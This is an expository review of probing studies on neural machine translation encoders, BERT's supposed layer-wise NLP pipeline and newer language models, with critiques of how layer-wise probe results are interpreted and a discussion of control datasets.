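In Belinkov and colleagues' experiments with Spanish as the target, semantic accuracy rose from 81.9% at layer 0 to 87.7% at layer 1, and the other three layers together added 0.9 points. In all five languages, semantic accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points between layers 1 and 2. They concluded that higher layers are better for semantics and that lower layers tend to be better for POS tagging, which is misleading as a statement about where the information first becomes readable.

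The POS half of the conclusion is weaker still, because accuracy peaked at layer 4 for Spanish and French. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that these languages are closer to English, which makes English parts of speech more useful in the upper layers. Translation quality could also explain the later peak. Ranking the five languages by BLEU score, from Spanish (49.1) through French, Russian and Arabic to Chinese (32.1), gives the same order as ranking them by the change in POS accuracy from layer 1 to layer 4. Five languages are too few to separate the two explanations, particularly as similarity to English probably makes translation easier too, and BLEU scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable.

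The semantic gains from layer 1 to layer 4 were statistically significant (p < 0.001) for every language except Chinese. With 265,500 test tokens, even a gain as small as Russian's 0.2 points can be significant. However, the test accounts only for chance in which words were in the test set. A translator trained from different random initial weights could have given a different result.

The table does show that semantic tags gained more from depth, or lost less, than POS tags in all five languages. The difference ranges from 0.2 points for French to 1.0 for Chinese. A difference in the same direction appeared when Belinkov and colleagues replaced the encoders with bidirectional ones, which read the sentence both ways. Averaged over the five languages, POS accuracy then fell from 93.3% at layer 1 to 92.8% at layer 4, while semantic accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.9%. Adding residual connections,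 which carry each layer's input past it, gave a similar pattern.

Reading in both directions helped far more than depth. It raised semantic accuracy at layer 1 by 3.5 points, and the best score exceeded the supposed upper bound of 91.41% set by a directly trained model. Such a model is therefore an upper bound only for networks with a similar architecture and training.

Results from encoders with fewer layers also cast doubt on the idea that an encoder needs many layers to represent meaning. Average semantic accuracy at the top layer was 88.7% in two-layer encoders, 88.4% in three-layer encoders and 88.2% in four-layer encoders. Layer 1 of the two-layer encoders scored 88.5%, higher than layer 4 of the four-layer encoders. The top layer had the best score at each depth, so a layer's position at the top may matter more than the number of layers below it. The decoder takes its information about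 the source sentence from the encoder's top layer, so training may favour encoding meaning there.

#### The tags that gain most

The averages hide larger differences between groups of semantic tags. Discourse relations gained the most between layers 1 and 4. These tags mark whether a word introduces a subordinate clause, joins two clauses or introduces an apposition, such as the name in "Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad". There were also clear gains for:

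- nouns, where the tags separate roles ("boxer") from concepts ("wheel");
- events and the tense of predicates;
- logical relations and quantifiers, such as "or" and "every";
- comparatives, superlatives and similar constructions.

Tense is part of the Penn Treebank's POS tags too, so the two tag sets don't divide neatly into grammar and meaning.

Layer 1 did better than layer 4 on modality, the group that includes "must", "may" and "not". There are only a few such words and most are unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them, and this is easier in layer 1, where word identity is more readable. The layers did not differ significantly on names of people, places and organisations, many of which were outside the translators' vocabulary.

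Belinkov and colleagues looked at sentences where the two layers' probes disagreed about discourse relations. The layer 1 probe wrongly tagged "because" and "after" as prepositions, and it often tagged an "and" between two clauses as if it joined single words. The layer 4 probe tagged these words correctly. Because the encoder processed sentences only from left to right, layer 4's advantage must have come from better use of the preceding words.

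Some of the disagreements came from errors in the labels, most of which had been assigned by a program. In two of the three examples where the layer 1 probe matched the label and the layer 4 probe didn't, "and" does join clauses, as the layer 4 probe predicted. But one of the layer 4 predictions that matched the label was probably wrong too. A dozen examples are too few to show whether the label errors make the gain from depth look smaller or larger than it is.

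### The effect of the target language

Changing the target language can change the source activations, because the encoder learns whatever helps the decoder. In the first study, Belinkov and colleagues kept the Arabic sentences the same and varied only the translations. Probes on the Arabic encoder did best when the network translated into English, second best when it translated into German, and worst when it translated into Hebrew. This order was unexpected because German and Hebrew have richer morphology than English, and Hebrew's is similar to Arabic's.

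They concluded that translating into languages with less morphology gives better activations for the source words, partly because those networks translate better overall. The autoencoder results showed that a high BLEU score doesn't guarantee good activations.

The second study's results don't fit the part about morphology. Chinese has very little inflection, yet the encoder trained to translate into Chinese had the lowest POS accuracy of the five at layer 4. The source language was English this time, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the second suggests that translation difficulty matters more than how much the target language inflects its words.

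The amount of training data matters too. With 200,000 sentences, about as many as in the first study, POS accuracy at layer 4 ranged from 87.4% for Chinese to 90.0% for Spanish. With 2 million sentences, it was 90.5% for Chinese and between 92.0% and 92.5% for the other four languages. Even with more data, the English autoencoder's semantic accuracy at layer 4 was only 82.1%, almost exactly the most-frequent-tag baseline, although its BLEU score was 96.6.

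### The decoder claim

MIT News reported in December 2017 that the lower layers of the encoder were good at distinguishing morphology but that, curiously, the higher layers of the decoder were not. The claim comes from the original version of the word-structure study, which Belinkov and colleagues had presented that summer. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) write in *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder* that, in that version, Belinkov's team found much less morphological information in the decoder but did not explain why.

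Dalvi and colleagues' probes predicted morphological tags much more accurately from an encoder than from a decoder. For German, accuracy was 89.5% from the encoder and 44.55% from the decoder. For Czech, it was 77.0% and 36.35%.

Belinkov and colleagues later published a revised version with new decoder results, and the large gap between encoder and decoder had disappeared. For Arabic, POS accuracy was 89.62% with the encoder and 86.71% with the decoder. For German, the decoder was slightly ahead, at 94.3% against 93.5% for the encoder's second layer. Belinkov and colleagues note in the revised version that the results have changed, but they don't explain why.

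#### A probable mix-up between words

The most likely reason is that the earlier probes learned the tag of the wrong word. At each step, a decoder receives the previous word of the translation and uses it to choose the next one. In "the dog barks", the activation produced after reading "dog" helps the network output "barks". Researchers could pair this activation with the tag of either word, and the choice greatly affects the results. The revised version reports POS accuracy for both, in percent.

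| Translator | Tag of the word just read | Tag of the next word |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| English–Czech | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| English–Arabic | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| German–English | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| French–English | 94.4 | 54.1 |

The next-word score for Czech, 36.3%, matches the 36.35% that Dalvi and colleagues reported for the word just read. Both studies used the same Czech tag set and collection of talks, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The German scores can't be compared because the studies used different tag sets.

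Dalvi and colleagues considered whether an activation mainly reflects the next word. They retrained their probes to predict the next word's tag, and accuracy dropped by almost 15%, so they kept their original pairing of activations and tags. If that pairing was already one word too far ahead, the check would have tested the word after next, and we would expect accuracy to drop.

Their other results also fit this explanation. Removing attention raised the decoder's accuracy from 44.55% to 50.26% for German, and they inferred that a decoder with attention has less need to learn morphology. In the revised study, which used the word just read, removing attention slightly lowered the Arabic decoder's accuracy, from 86.71% to 85.54%. The encoder's accuracy fell much more, from 89.62% to 74.10%.

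Dalvi and colleagues also gave the probe the encoder's activation for the source word that received the most attention, which raised German accuracy to 60.34%. The decoder attends to a source word to output the next word of the translation, so this activation should be particularly useful for predicting the next word's tag. All of this evidence is indirect, and neither paper confirms the mistake.

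The revised scores also have a weakness, because the decoder has just received the word whose tag the probe predicts, and the probe may get much of its accuracy from the word's identity. The revised study gives no most-frequent-tag baseline for the decoder, so it is hard to judge how much morphology the decoder has computed. A low next-word score doesn't show that the decoder is bad at morphology, because several words may be acceptable at a given point in a translation and no probe can reliably predict which one the human translator chose.

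#### Retraining with morphological labels

Dalvi and colleagues went on to teach the decoder morphology directly. They tried three methods:

- **Joint generation.** The network outputs the translation and then the morphological tags of all its words as one long sequence.
- **Joint-data learning.** Every source sentence occurs twice in the training data. A marker at the start tells the network whether to output words or tags.
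- **Multi-task learning.** The decoder gets a second output layer, so that it predicts a word and its tag from the same activation.

Multi-task learning maximises a weighted sum of two terms,

(1 − λ) Σ log P(t | s) + λ Σ log P(m | s),

where s is the source sentence, t is the translation, m is its sequence of tags, and λ sets how much the tags count. With λ = 0, the network learns only to translate, and with λ = 1, it learns only to tag. Tagging was best at λ = 1, but translation was best at λ = 0.2 for every language pair.

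Joint generation made the translations worse. The other two methods improved them by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points. Multi-task learning did slightly better overall, and the gains were largest from English into German. Gains into Czech were smaller, perhaps because there was 40% less training data.

According to Dalvi and colleagues, the 3 percent gain that MIT News reported was in tagging accuracy, not translation. A mix-up in the probe's labels wouldn't affect the gain in translation, because BLEU scores don't depend on a probe, but it would undermine the reason for the experiment. Extra grammatical labels can help a translation model even if its decoder wasn't especially short of information about morphology.

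### The larger study of 2019

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) repeated much of this work in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, using stronger baselines, about 2.5 million sentence pairs and linear probes. Many of the encoders were bidirectional and had four layers.

For POS tags, the new scores are much further above the most-frequent-tag baseline than those in the earlier study. In English, the baseline was 90.1%, the probe reached 95.8%, and a network trained directly on the tags reached 97.7%. The probe covered 75% of the gap between the baseline and the directly trained network, compared with 15% in the earlier study. In German and French, it covered about 56%. Several changes probably contributed. The translators read characters in both directions, the probe received all the layers at once, and the tagged text came from the translators'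 own training data, so fewer words were unfamiliar.

Layer 1 was again the best single layer for morphology. The result held in encoders and decoders with two, three and four layers, and accuracy usually declined gradually above layer 1. It no longer depends on an MLP probe or on one small set of talks. However, a probe on all the layers together did significantly better than a probe on layer 1, so the upper layers also contain some useful information about morphology. (Part of the improvement may come from giving the probe four times as many numbers.)

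The study also found that morphology is easier to read from the lower layers of both the encoder and the decoder, contrary to the MIT News account, which contrasted low encoder layers with high decoder layers. In several cases, probes on the decoder did better than probes on the encoder, even though the decoder reads in only one direction.

#### Word pieces and characters

The translation networks in the first study took either words or characters as input. By 2019, most translation networks used words split into pieces by byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent sequences of letters and may split "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". The program Morfessor is designed to split words into their meaningful parts, such as "shoot" and "ing".

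Characters were best for morphology, followed by Morfessor's pieces, byte-pair encoding and whole words. Characters beat words by up to 14 points in languages with rich inflection but by only 1.2 in English. For grammatical relations between words, both kinds of word piece did better than characters. Belinkov and colleagues wondered whether character-based encoders need more layers, because splitting a sentence into characters makes it much longer. A third layer let characters catch up with Morfessor's pieces for only one of the two language pairs they tested.

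#### Grammatical relations and random weights

To test for syntax, the researchers gave the probe the activations of two related words and had it predict the relation, such as subject or object. Higher layers gave better results, with layer 4 the best except in the French encoder, where layer 3 was. Layers 3 and 4 also did better than the lower layers on supertags. The study confirms the earlier finding that semantic tags are easier to predict from higher layers. It also found that translation networks trained on several languages represent many of these properties better than those trained on one language pair.

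Grammatical relations provide better evidence for a division between layers than the small differences in semantic tags, because the researchers compared the trained encoders with encoders that had random weights. Accuracy on relations rose with each layer in the trained encoders but fell after layer 1 in the random ones, so training must be responsible for the rise. The peak for parts of speech at layer 1 lacks this support, since Zhang and Bowman found the same peak in untrained LSTMs.

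## Worked case: grammar and meaning in language models

Some older language-processing programs worked as a pipeline. One component tagged the parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later components worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. BERT was built without such components and trained on 3.3 billion words of English to fill in blanked-out words and judge whether one sentence followed another. But *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that its layers handle the same tasks in the same order.

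### Two summaries of a profile

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used eight edge-probing tasks: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, the properties of participants in an event, and relations between two nouns. They didn't probe each layer alone, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and the upper layers may discard some of it. Their probe read a weighted sum of all the layers. For word i, this is

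h_i = γ Σ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ), with s = softmax(a),

where ℓ runs from 0 to the last layer L. The list a has one learned number per layer, softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to one, and γ scales the result. The weights and the probe train together. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

C = Σ ℓ s_ℓ

The other summary requires a series of probes. Probe P_ℓ gets a mixture of layers 0 to ℓ, so each probe in the series has access to one more layer than the one before it. The gain from layer ℓ is

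Δ_ℓ = F1(P_ℓ) − F1(P_(ℓ−1)),

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by the gains, starting from layer 1:

E = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

This roughly estimates the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, ignoring the examples it could solve from layer 0 and those it never solves.

The two summaries can disagree. The table gives invented figures for a network with four layers above layer 0. The F1 columns are for a probe that reads all layers up to and including that row's layer.

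| Layer | Task A, weight | Task A, F1 | Task B, weight | Task B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 90 | 0.2 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 94 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 95 | 0.2 | 65 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 95 | 0.2 | 70 |

Both tasks have a centre of gravity of 2.0. Task A's weight is concentrated on layer 2, while task B's is spread equally, which puts the centre at the midpoint. The expected layer is lower for task A, at (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4, than for task B, at 2.5, because most of task A's gains come from layer 1.

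The learned weights must be interpreted carefully, since a layer with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with larger activations. The weights don't seem arbitrary, though. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied the same method to a Dutch BERT and to multilingual BERT, and the weights mostly formed smooth curves across the layers, even though the probe had no information about which layers were neighbours.

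### The order in BERT and ELMo

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same order with both summaries in the 24-layer BERT-large. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and finally coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The summaries differed a lot in where they placed the tasks. For many tasks, the largest gains came from layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can label many examples correctly from shallow statistics, while the hard ones may need much higher layers. The highest weights tended to fall on or just above the last layer that improved the score.

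The weights for grammatical tasks were concentrated in a few layers, while those for tasks about meaning were more spread out. For relations between nouns and for the properties of participants, the weights were nearly equal across the network. Named entities fit the pipeline poorly. The probe classified many of them correctly at layer 1, so their expected layer was low. Scores still kept improving in the higher layers, perhaps because some entities require fine distinctions, such as between an organisation and a country.

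ELMo, which has only two LSTM layers above its word vectors, showed no such sequence. Its first LSTM layer was the most informative for all eight tasks.

The order in BERT also holds only on average. Tenney, Das and Pavlick traced the probes' predictions through BERT-base for ambiguous sentences, which they had to search for because 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the predictions had settled by layer 2 or 3 on "toronto" as the one being smoked. The probes first labelled it as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role came before the type of entity, the reverse of the usual order. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a date and an ordinary noun, then identified "china today" as the name of a TV network.

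Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe this as the model revising its earlier decisions, but a separately trained probe made each prediction, and BERT never output a label. "Toronto" could have stayed equally ambiguous in the activations while the probes learned to weigh the evidence differently.

### Challenges to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested how closely each summary follows the pipeline order. Across the eight tasks, the correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few tasks (p = 0.44).

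They also object to the expected layer. If a task's gains are spread evenly over 24 layers, the expected layer is 12.5, even though no layer contributes more than the others. In BERT, the concentration of a task's gains correlated with the pipeline order (−0.87) almost as strongly as the expected layer did. A high expected layer may therefore mean that a task has no particular location.

Niu and colleagues suggest looking at the order of the gains instead of weighting them by layer number. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by gain and compared this ranking with depth using Kendall's τ. This statistic measures how often two rankings agree on which of two items comes first. A value of 1 would mean that the gain shrinks with every layer, and deeper tasks should have lower values.

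| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.493 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Phrases | 0.413 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Properties of participants | 0.370 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Relations between nouns | 0.261 |

Parts of speech still come first, but coreference moves from the end of the pipeline to just before phrases. Niu and colleagues had to read the rankings off the original paper's bar charts, so small differences in this table may not be reliable. They also point out that in all eight tasks the largest gain came from one of the first four layers, and in six of them it came from layer 1.

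These results are stronger evidence against separate stages than against a trend across layers. A task whose gains are spread evenly still gets half of them from the upper half of the network, so its gains come later on average than those for parts of speech. Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim inconclusive and think the data are equally consistent with grammar and meaning running in parallel through all the layers.

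Niu and colleagues found the same problem in a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had concluded that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That study probed single layers for ten properties of sentences. All three syntactic properties and four of the five semantic ones scored highest between layers 6 and 9. Kendall's τ between each property's best layer and the three-level order was 0.60 with the surface properties included and 0.27 without them. Part of the overlap may come from how the properties were classified, because the "semantic" ones included tense and the number of the subject, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammar.

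#### Length and position

The order also depends on which examples are in the dataset. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) looked at context length, which is how long a stretch of text a prediction requires. By changing the mix of context lengths, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

For example, suppose a probe needs layer 2 to identify grammatical relations over short distances and layer 8 over long ones, and layers 3 and 9 for coreference. Coreference then comes one layer later at either distance. But if 80% of the grammatical relations are long and 80% of the coreference examples are short, the average layer is 6.8 for grammatical relations and 4.2 for coreference, so coreference seems to come first. In ordinary text, the bias probably goes the other way. A subject is usually close to its verb, while "he"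 may refer to someone mentioned several sentences ago, so coreference could seem to belong to higher layers just because its distances are longer.

Information about sentence length and word position fades in BERT's higher layers. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), a probe estimated the number of words in a sentence from the sentence's averaged activations. It was exactly right 91% of the time at the first layer and 44% at the last. BERT receives position information with its input, so a probe may do well on a task in the lower layers partly because sentence length or word position is a useful clue.

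The best layer can also depend on which word the probe reads. Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that learns to weight words and layers separately for each sentence, and ran it on the ten properties from the 2019 study. For nine of them, it usually relied on the same word at every layer, such as the verb for tense. For the tenth, the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, it relied on different words at different layers. Prepositions got the most weight around layer 3 on average and nouns around layer 7, even though both are at the same level of the supposed pipeline.

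The layer weights were much less stable than the word weights. On the task of detecting two swapped words, the layer with the highest weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.2 layers in one run and 0.8 in another that differed only in its random seed. GridLoc includes a recurrent network, so its weights may partly reflect what that network can use most easily.

#### Where information first appears

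A pipeline is a claim about when information becomes available, but researchers usually look for the layer where the score is highest. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured the first of these with a local version of conditional probing. The baseline for each layer is the layer directly below it:

gain_i = Acc(layers i and i − 1 together) − Acc(layer i − 1)

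They trained small MLP probes on BERT models for seven languages and averaged ten runs. One pair of tasks separated words that had their most frequent POS tag from words with some other tag, such as "book" as a verb. In the other pair, one task was to find a word's head and the other was to find the head of that head. They expected the harder task in each pair to need deeper layers. The table gives averages over the seven models.

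| Task | Layer with the best accuracy | Layer with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Other tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Head | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Head of the head | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Accuracy is usually highest near the middle of the network, but most of the new information appears in the lowest layers. The first three layers supplied about three quarters of the total gain for both kinds of tag. By this measure, the harder tasks also no longer come at later layers than the easier ones. For the most frequent tags, this may be because a probe already does well at layer 0, which leaves little to gain in later layers.

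The models varied a great deal. Accuracy on the less usual tags peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the orderings aren't robust, although all seven models had the same number of layers and the same basic design.

### Why a flat curve is to be expected

Both the early gains and the unstable peaks make sense because each transformer block only adds its output F to the residual stream. Suppose that a linear probe with weights w can read tense from the vector h. One block later, the same probe computes

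w · (h + F) = w · h + w · F.

If the block adds nothing in the direction of w, then w · F = 0 and the probe's result stays the same. A property that one block has written into the stream remains readable until a later block interferes with it, even if no later block does anything with it. (In BERT, each block also normalises the sum, so the copy isn't exact.)

Interference can lower accuracy slowly. Suppose that w · h is 2 for past-tense verbs and −2 for all others at layer 5, and that each later block adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in this direction. Accuracy would still be above 99.9% at layer 9 and about 99.4% at layer 12. With a test set of a few thousand words, any layer from 5 to 9 could score highest by chance. Real profiles can be this flat. In the 2019 study of ten properties, accuracy on tense differed by at most 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, as Niu and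 colleagues point out.

Li and Subramani's results are some evidence for this. In the middle layers, their probes predicted a word's lexeme with 60% to 90% accuracy from the residual stream but only about 20% to 40% from the attention block's output, so much of the information had probably come from earlier layers.

A rise in the curve is therefore more informative than a plateau, because a block must have added information or made existing information easier to read. A fall is also informative, since information stays in the stream unless something overwrites or obscures it. The position of the peak is not very informative unless the layers around it score clearly lower.

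### Current models

BERT dates from 2018, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found several different profiles in newer models.

#### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani tested BERT and newer model families such as Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. For English, linear probes predicted inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth, as expected. Accuracy in predicting the lexeme fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions, and least in models with more than 5 billion weights.

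Lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25% in Turkish, but was still 60% to 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Turkish has many rare word forms, and the probes made most of their mistakes on rare words. A probe with few examples of each lexeme will lose accuracy first when the information becomes harder to read, so the Turkish result may reflect the data as much as the models.

Li and Subramani also probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at several points during training. Inflection was easy to predict at every point. Accuracy on the lexeme was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards, so the loss of word identity in the upper layers is at least partly learned.

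#### A valley in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that information about word identity doesn't simply decline across layers. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce embeddings for search and comparison. At each layer, they used a linear probe to identify the input token. The probe computed z = Wh + b and compared the direction of z with the model's input embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

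Accuracy was high in the lowest layers, was lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered and then dropped again near the end. The difference from Li and Subramani's profile may come from the task, because a lexeme covers several word forms and a token is often a piece of a word. The probe also had to map each activation back to the input embeddings, which may suit some layers better than others.

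Meaning became harder to read in the same layers where word identity did, contrary to what one might expect. Rizwan and colleagues tested sentence vectors from every layer on a standard set of embedding tasks. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, worsened or stagnated in the middle layers, and then recovered. Clustering and reranking didn't show this dip.

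They also measured how strongly shared words affect the vectors. Each test had three sentences, for example:

- A white cup stands on a black table.
- On the black table, there is a white cup.
- A black cup stands on a white table.

A layer passed if the two sentences with the same meaning were closer to each other than either was to the third. (The example is made up, but the tests included swaps like it.) Failures occurred at every depth, but they were most common in the middle layers and less common in the upper ones. The embedding models were almost perfect when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but often failed when only an attribute or a relation had changed. These tests compare distances without training a classifier, so a probe might still be able to tell the sentences apart at a layer that failed.

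#### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

A language model gives every sentence a probability, but an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one if its words are common enough. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether models represent grammaticality separately from probability. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, using the activation at the last token. The six models were OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Gemma 2, all without instruction tuning.

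The middle layers generally did best. Wang and colleagues chose the layer using only the artificial sentences, then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or judged. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English better than the model's probabilities did, but it was worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences, as expected if it mainly detects grammar.

Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

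| Language | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

When the task was to choose between two nearly identical Dutch sentences, the probabilities did slightly better, with 86% against 84%. Comparing such similar sentences cancels out most of the differences in probability that don't come from grammar.

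Information about grammaticality is spread widely across the network, despite the advantage of the middle layers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues joined the activations of all layers and let a probe use only 0.01% of the entries, about ten numbers. The probe still worked well, and even probes that used randomly chosen entries did better than guessing.

#### Idioms in two small models

Probe accuracy can change across layers in opposite ways in two models of the same size. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression to separate 20 idiomatic sentences ("bite the bullet") from 20 ordinary ones ("the dog is outside"). In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose to 97.5% by layer 12 and stayed there through layer 16, the last. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was highest at layer 0, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the final layer.

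With 40 sentences, 97.5% is 39 correct and 85% is 34, so a handful of sentences could change either profile. The peak at layer 0 also calls for caution, because the probe must have separated the sentences there by their vocabulary rather than by whether a phrase had an idiomatic meaning.

The researchers also gave the probe only 15 entries per layer, chosen because they explained much of the variation between sentences. The entries that vary most don't necessarily distinguish idioms, particularly in models with a few extreme values. Probes on the full activations might have shown a smaller difference between the two models. The experiment is a reason to check each model separately, but it doesn't establish how either one represents idioms.

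### A count of 147 studies

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what transformer language models know about syntax, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025. They classed 147 of them as probing-based, including some that combined probes with other methods. In 85% of these, researchers reported recovering syntactic information from the activations. The remaining studies had mixed results or failed.

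The reviewers could identify which layers probes did best on in 56 studies, and these were most often the middle layers. They add that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective, and that researchers usually describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere.

Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have inflated the 85%. If studies without a clear success were half as likely to be published as successful ones, the true rate would be 74%. If they were a quarter as likely, it would be 59%, which is still a majority.

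A lack of controls is harder to correct for, because it affects what a success means. Zhang and Bowman's probes recovered some syntax even from LSTMs with random weights, and a count of successes would include that result. The review records whether a study reported success, so a "yes" can mean that a probe beat a random network by a wide margin or that nobody compared it with anything.

Another finding of the review suggests that probes succeed too easily. The success rate of probing studies hardly differed between kinds of grammar, even though behavioural tests showed clear differences, with models finding agreement, for example, easier than negation.

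The studies aren't independent either, because many of the papers that agree with each other measure the same few networks. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results in the database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

Flat curves are probably under-represented among the 56, because a researcher who finds one has no best layer to report. A peak in the middle is also the most likely result for almost any property that depends on context, because the lowest layers haven't yet gathered the context and training pushes the last layers towards predicting a word. The count of peaks therefore supports starting with the middle layers when looking for syntax, but it is weak evidence that syntactic processing happens there.

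### Choosing a layer for features

People who feed a language model's activations into another program, such as a search engine or a classifier, must choose which layer to take them from. The default is usually the last layer, but several studies suggest that another layer is often better.

According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues argued in 2025 that activations become more compressed towards the middle of the network and expand again afterwards, and that the most compressed layers provide the best features. One measure of this compression is prompt entropy, which is low when the vectors of a text vary in only a few directions.

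Rizwan and colleagues found the same compression in most of their models but reached a different conclusion about its use. The valley in their scores, at 40% to 60% of the network's depth, falls in the compressed layers and those just above, where Skean and colleagues expected the best features. Rizwan's group got its best scores mostly in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. A model that showed little compression had a similar valley, so compression may not be the cause. Both groups advise against using the final layer by default, but a user who took the middle layer instead could get the worst features for some tasks.

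Comparing the layers on the task itself is safer. Researchers should choose the layer on development data, because the highest of 30 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. A learned mixture of layers avoids the choice but requires storing all of them. For features in a language model, the score without controls is usually the right guide, because someone who only wants a good classifier doesn't need to know whether the network or the probe is responsible for the score.

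The same procedure applies to labels outside linguistics, such as whether a statement is true, an answer is deceptive or a claim is made up. Researchers train a probe at each layer and choose the best one on development examples, but a shortcut in the data can determine which layer scores highest. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, which studied analogies in Llama 3 models. Their probes ranked candidates by how well they matched a given text, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. For stories that illustrate the same proverb, the score barely varied across layers, staying between 0.33 and 0.35. For parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, it rose from about 0.74 in the lowest layers to a peak of 0.93 or 0.94 around layers 8 and 9. However, parallel phrases tend to be close together, and ranking the candidates only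 by their distance in the text, without any activations, scored 0.98. Researchers need to run the same kind of test on a probe for truth or deception, for instance by comparing it with a classifier that uses only the statement's topic or length, before concluding that the model represents truth at the probe's best layer.

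## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe's score doesn't depend on the network's output, so a high score shows only that the activations correlate with a property. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and network a main limitation of probing. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers either train a network on data where the property can't help, or change an existing network's activations and observe the effect on its output.

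### Networks with no need for a property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, a task in which the network receives two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They started with the 392,702 training pairs of a corpus called MultiNLI and kept only those in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since tense is the same in every example, it can't help the network predict the answer. They call such a selection a control dataset and made two more, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size.

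The table gives the accuracy of an MLP probe on sentence vectors from a bidirectional LSTM that averages its activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Training pairs | Random sample (%) | Control dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did almost as well when the network didn't need the property as when it did. The probe couldn't have memorised the answers, because the words that reveal the property were different in its training and test sets.

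Most of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When networks trained on the full corpus started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors, accuracy was almost the same for the network trained only on past-tense sentences (63.1%) as for the one trained on a random sample (63.8%). Part of that accuracy may not depend on training the network, since probes can also read some grammar from networks with random weights.

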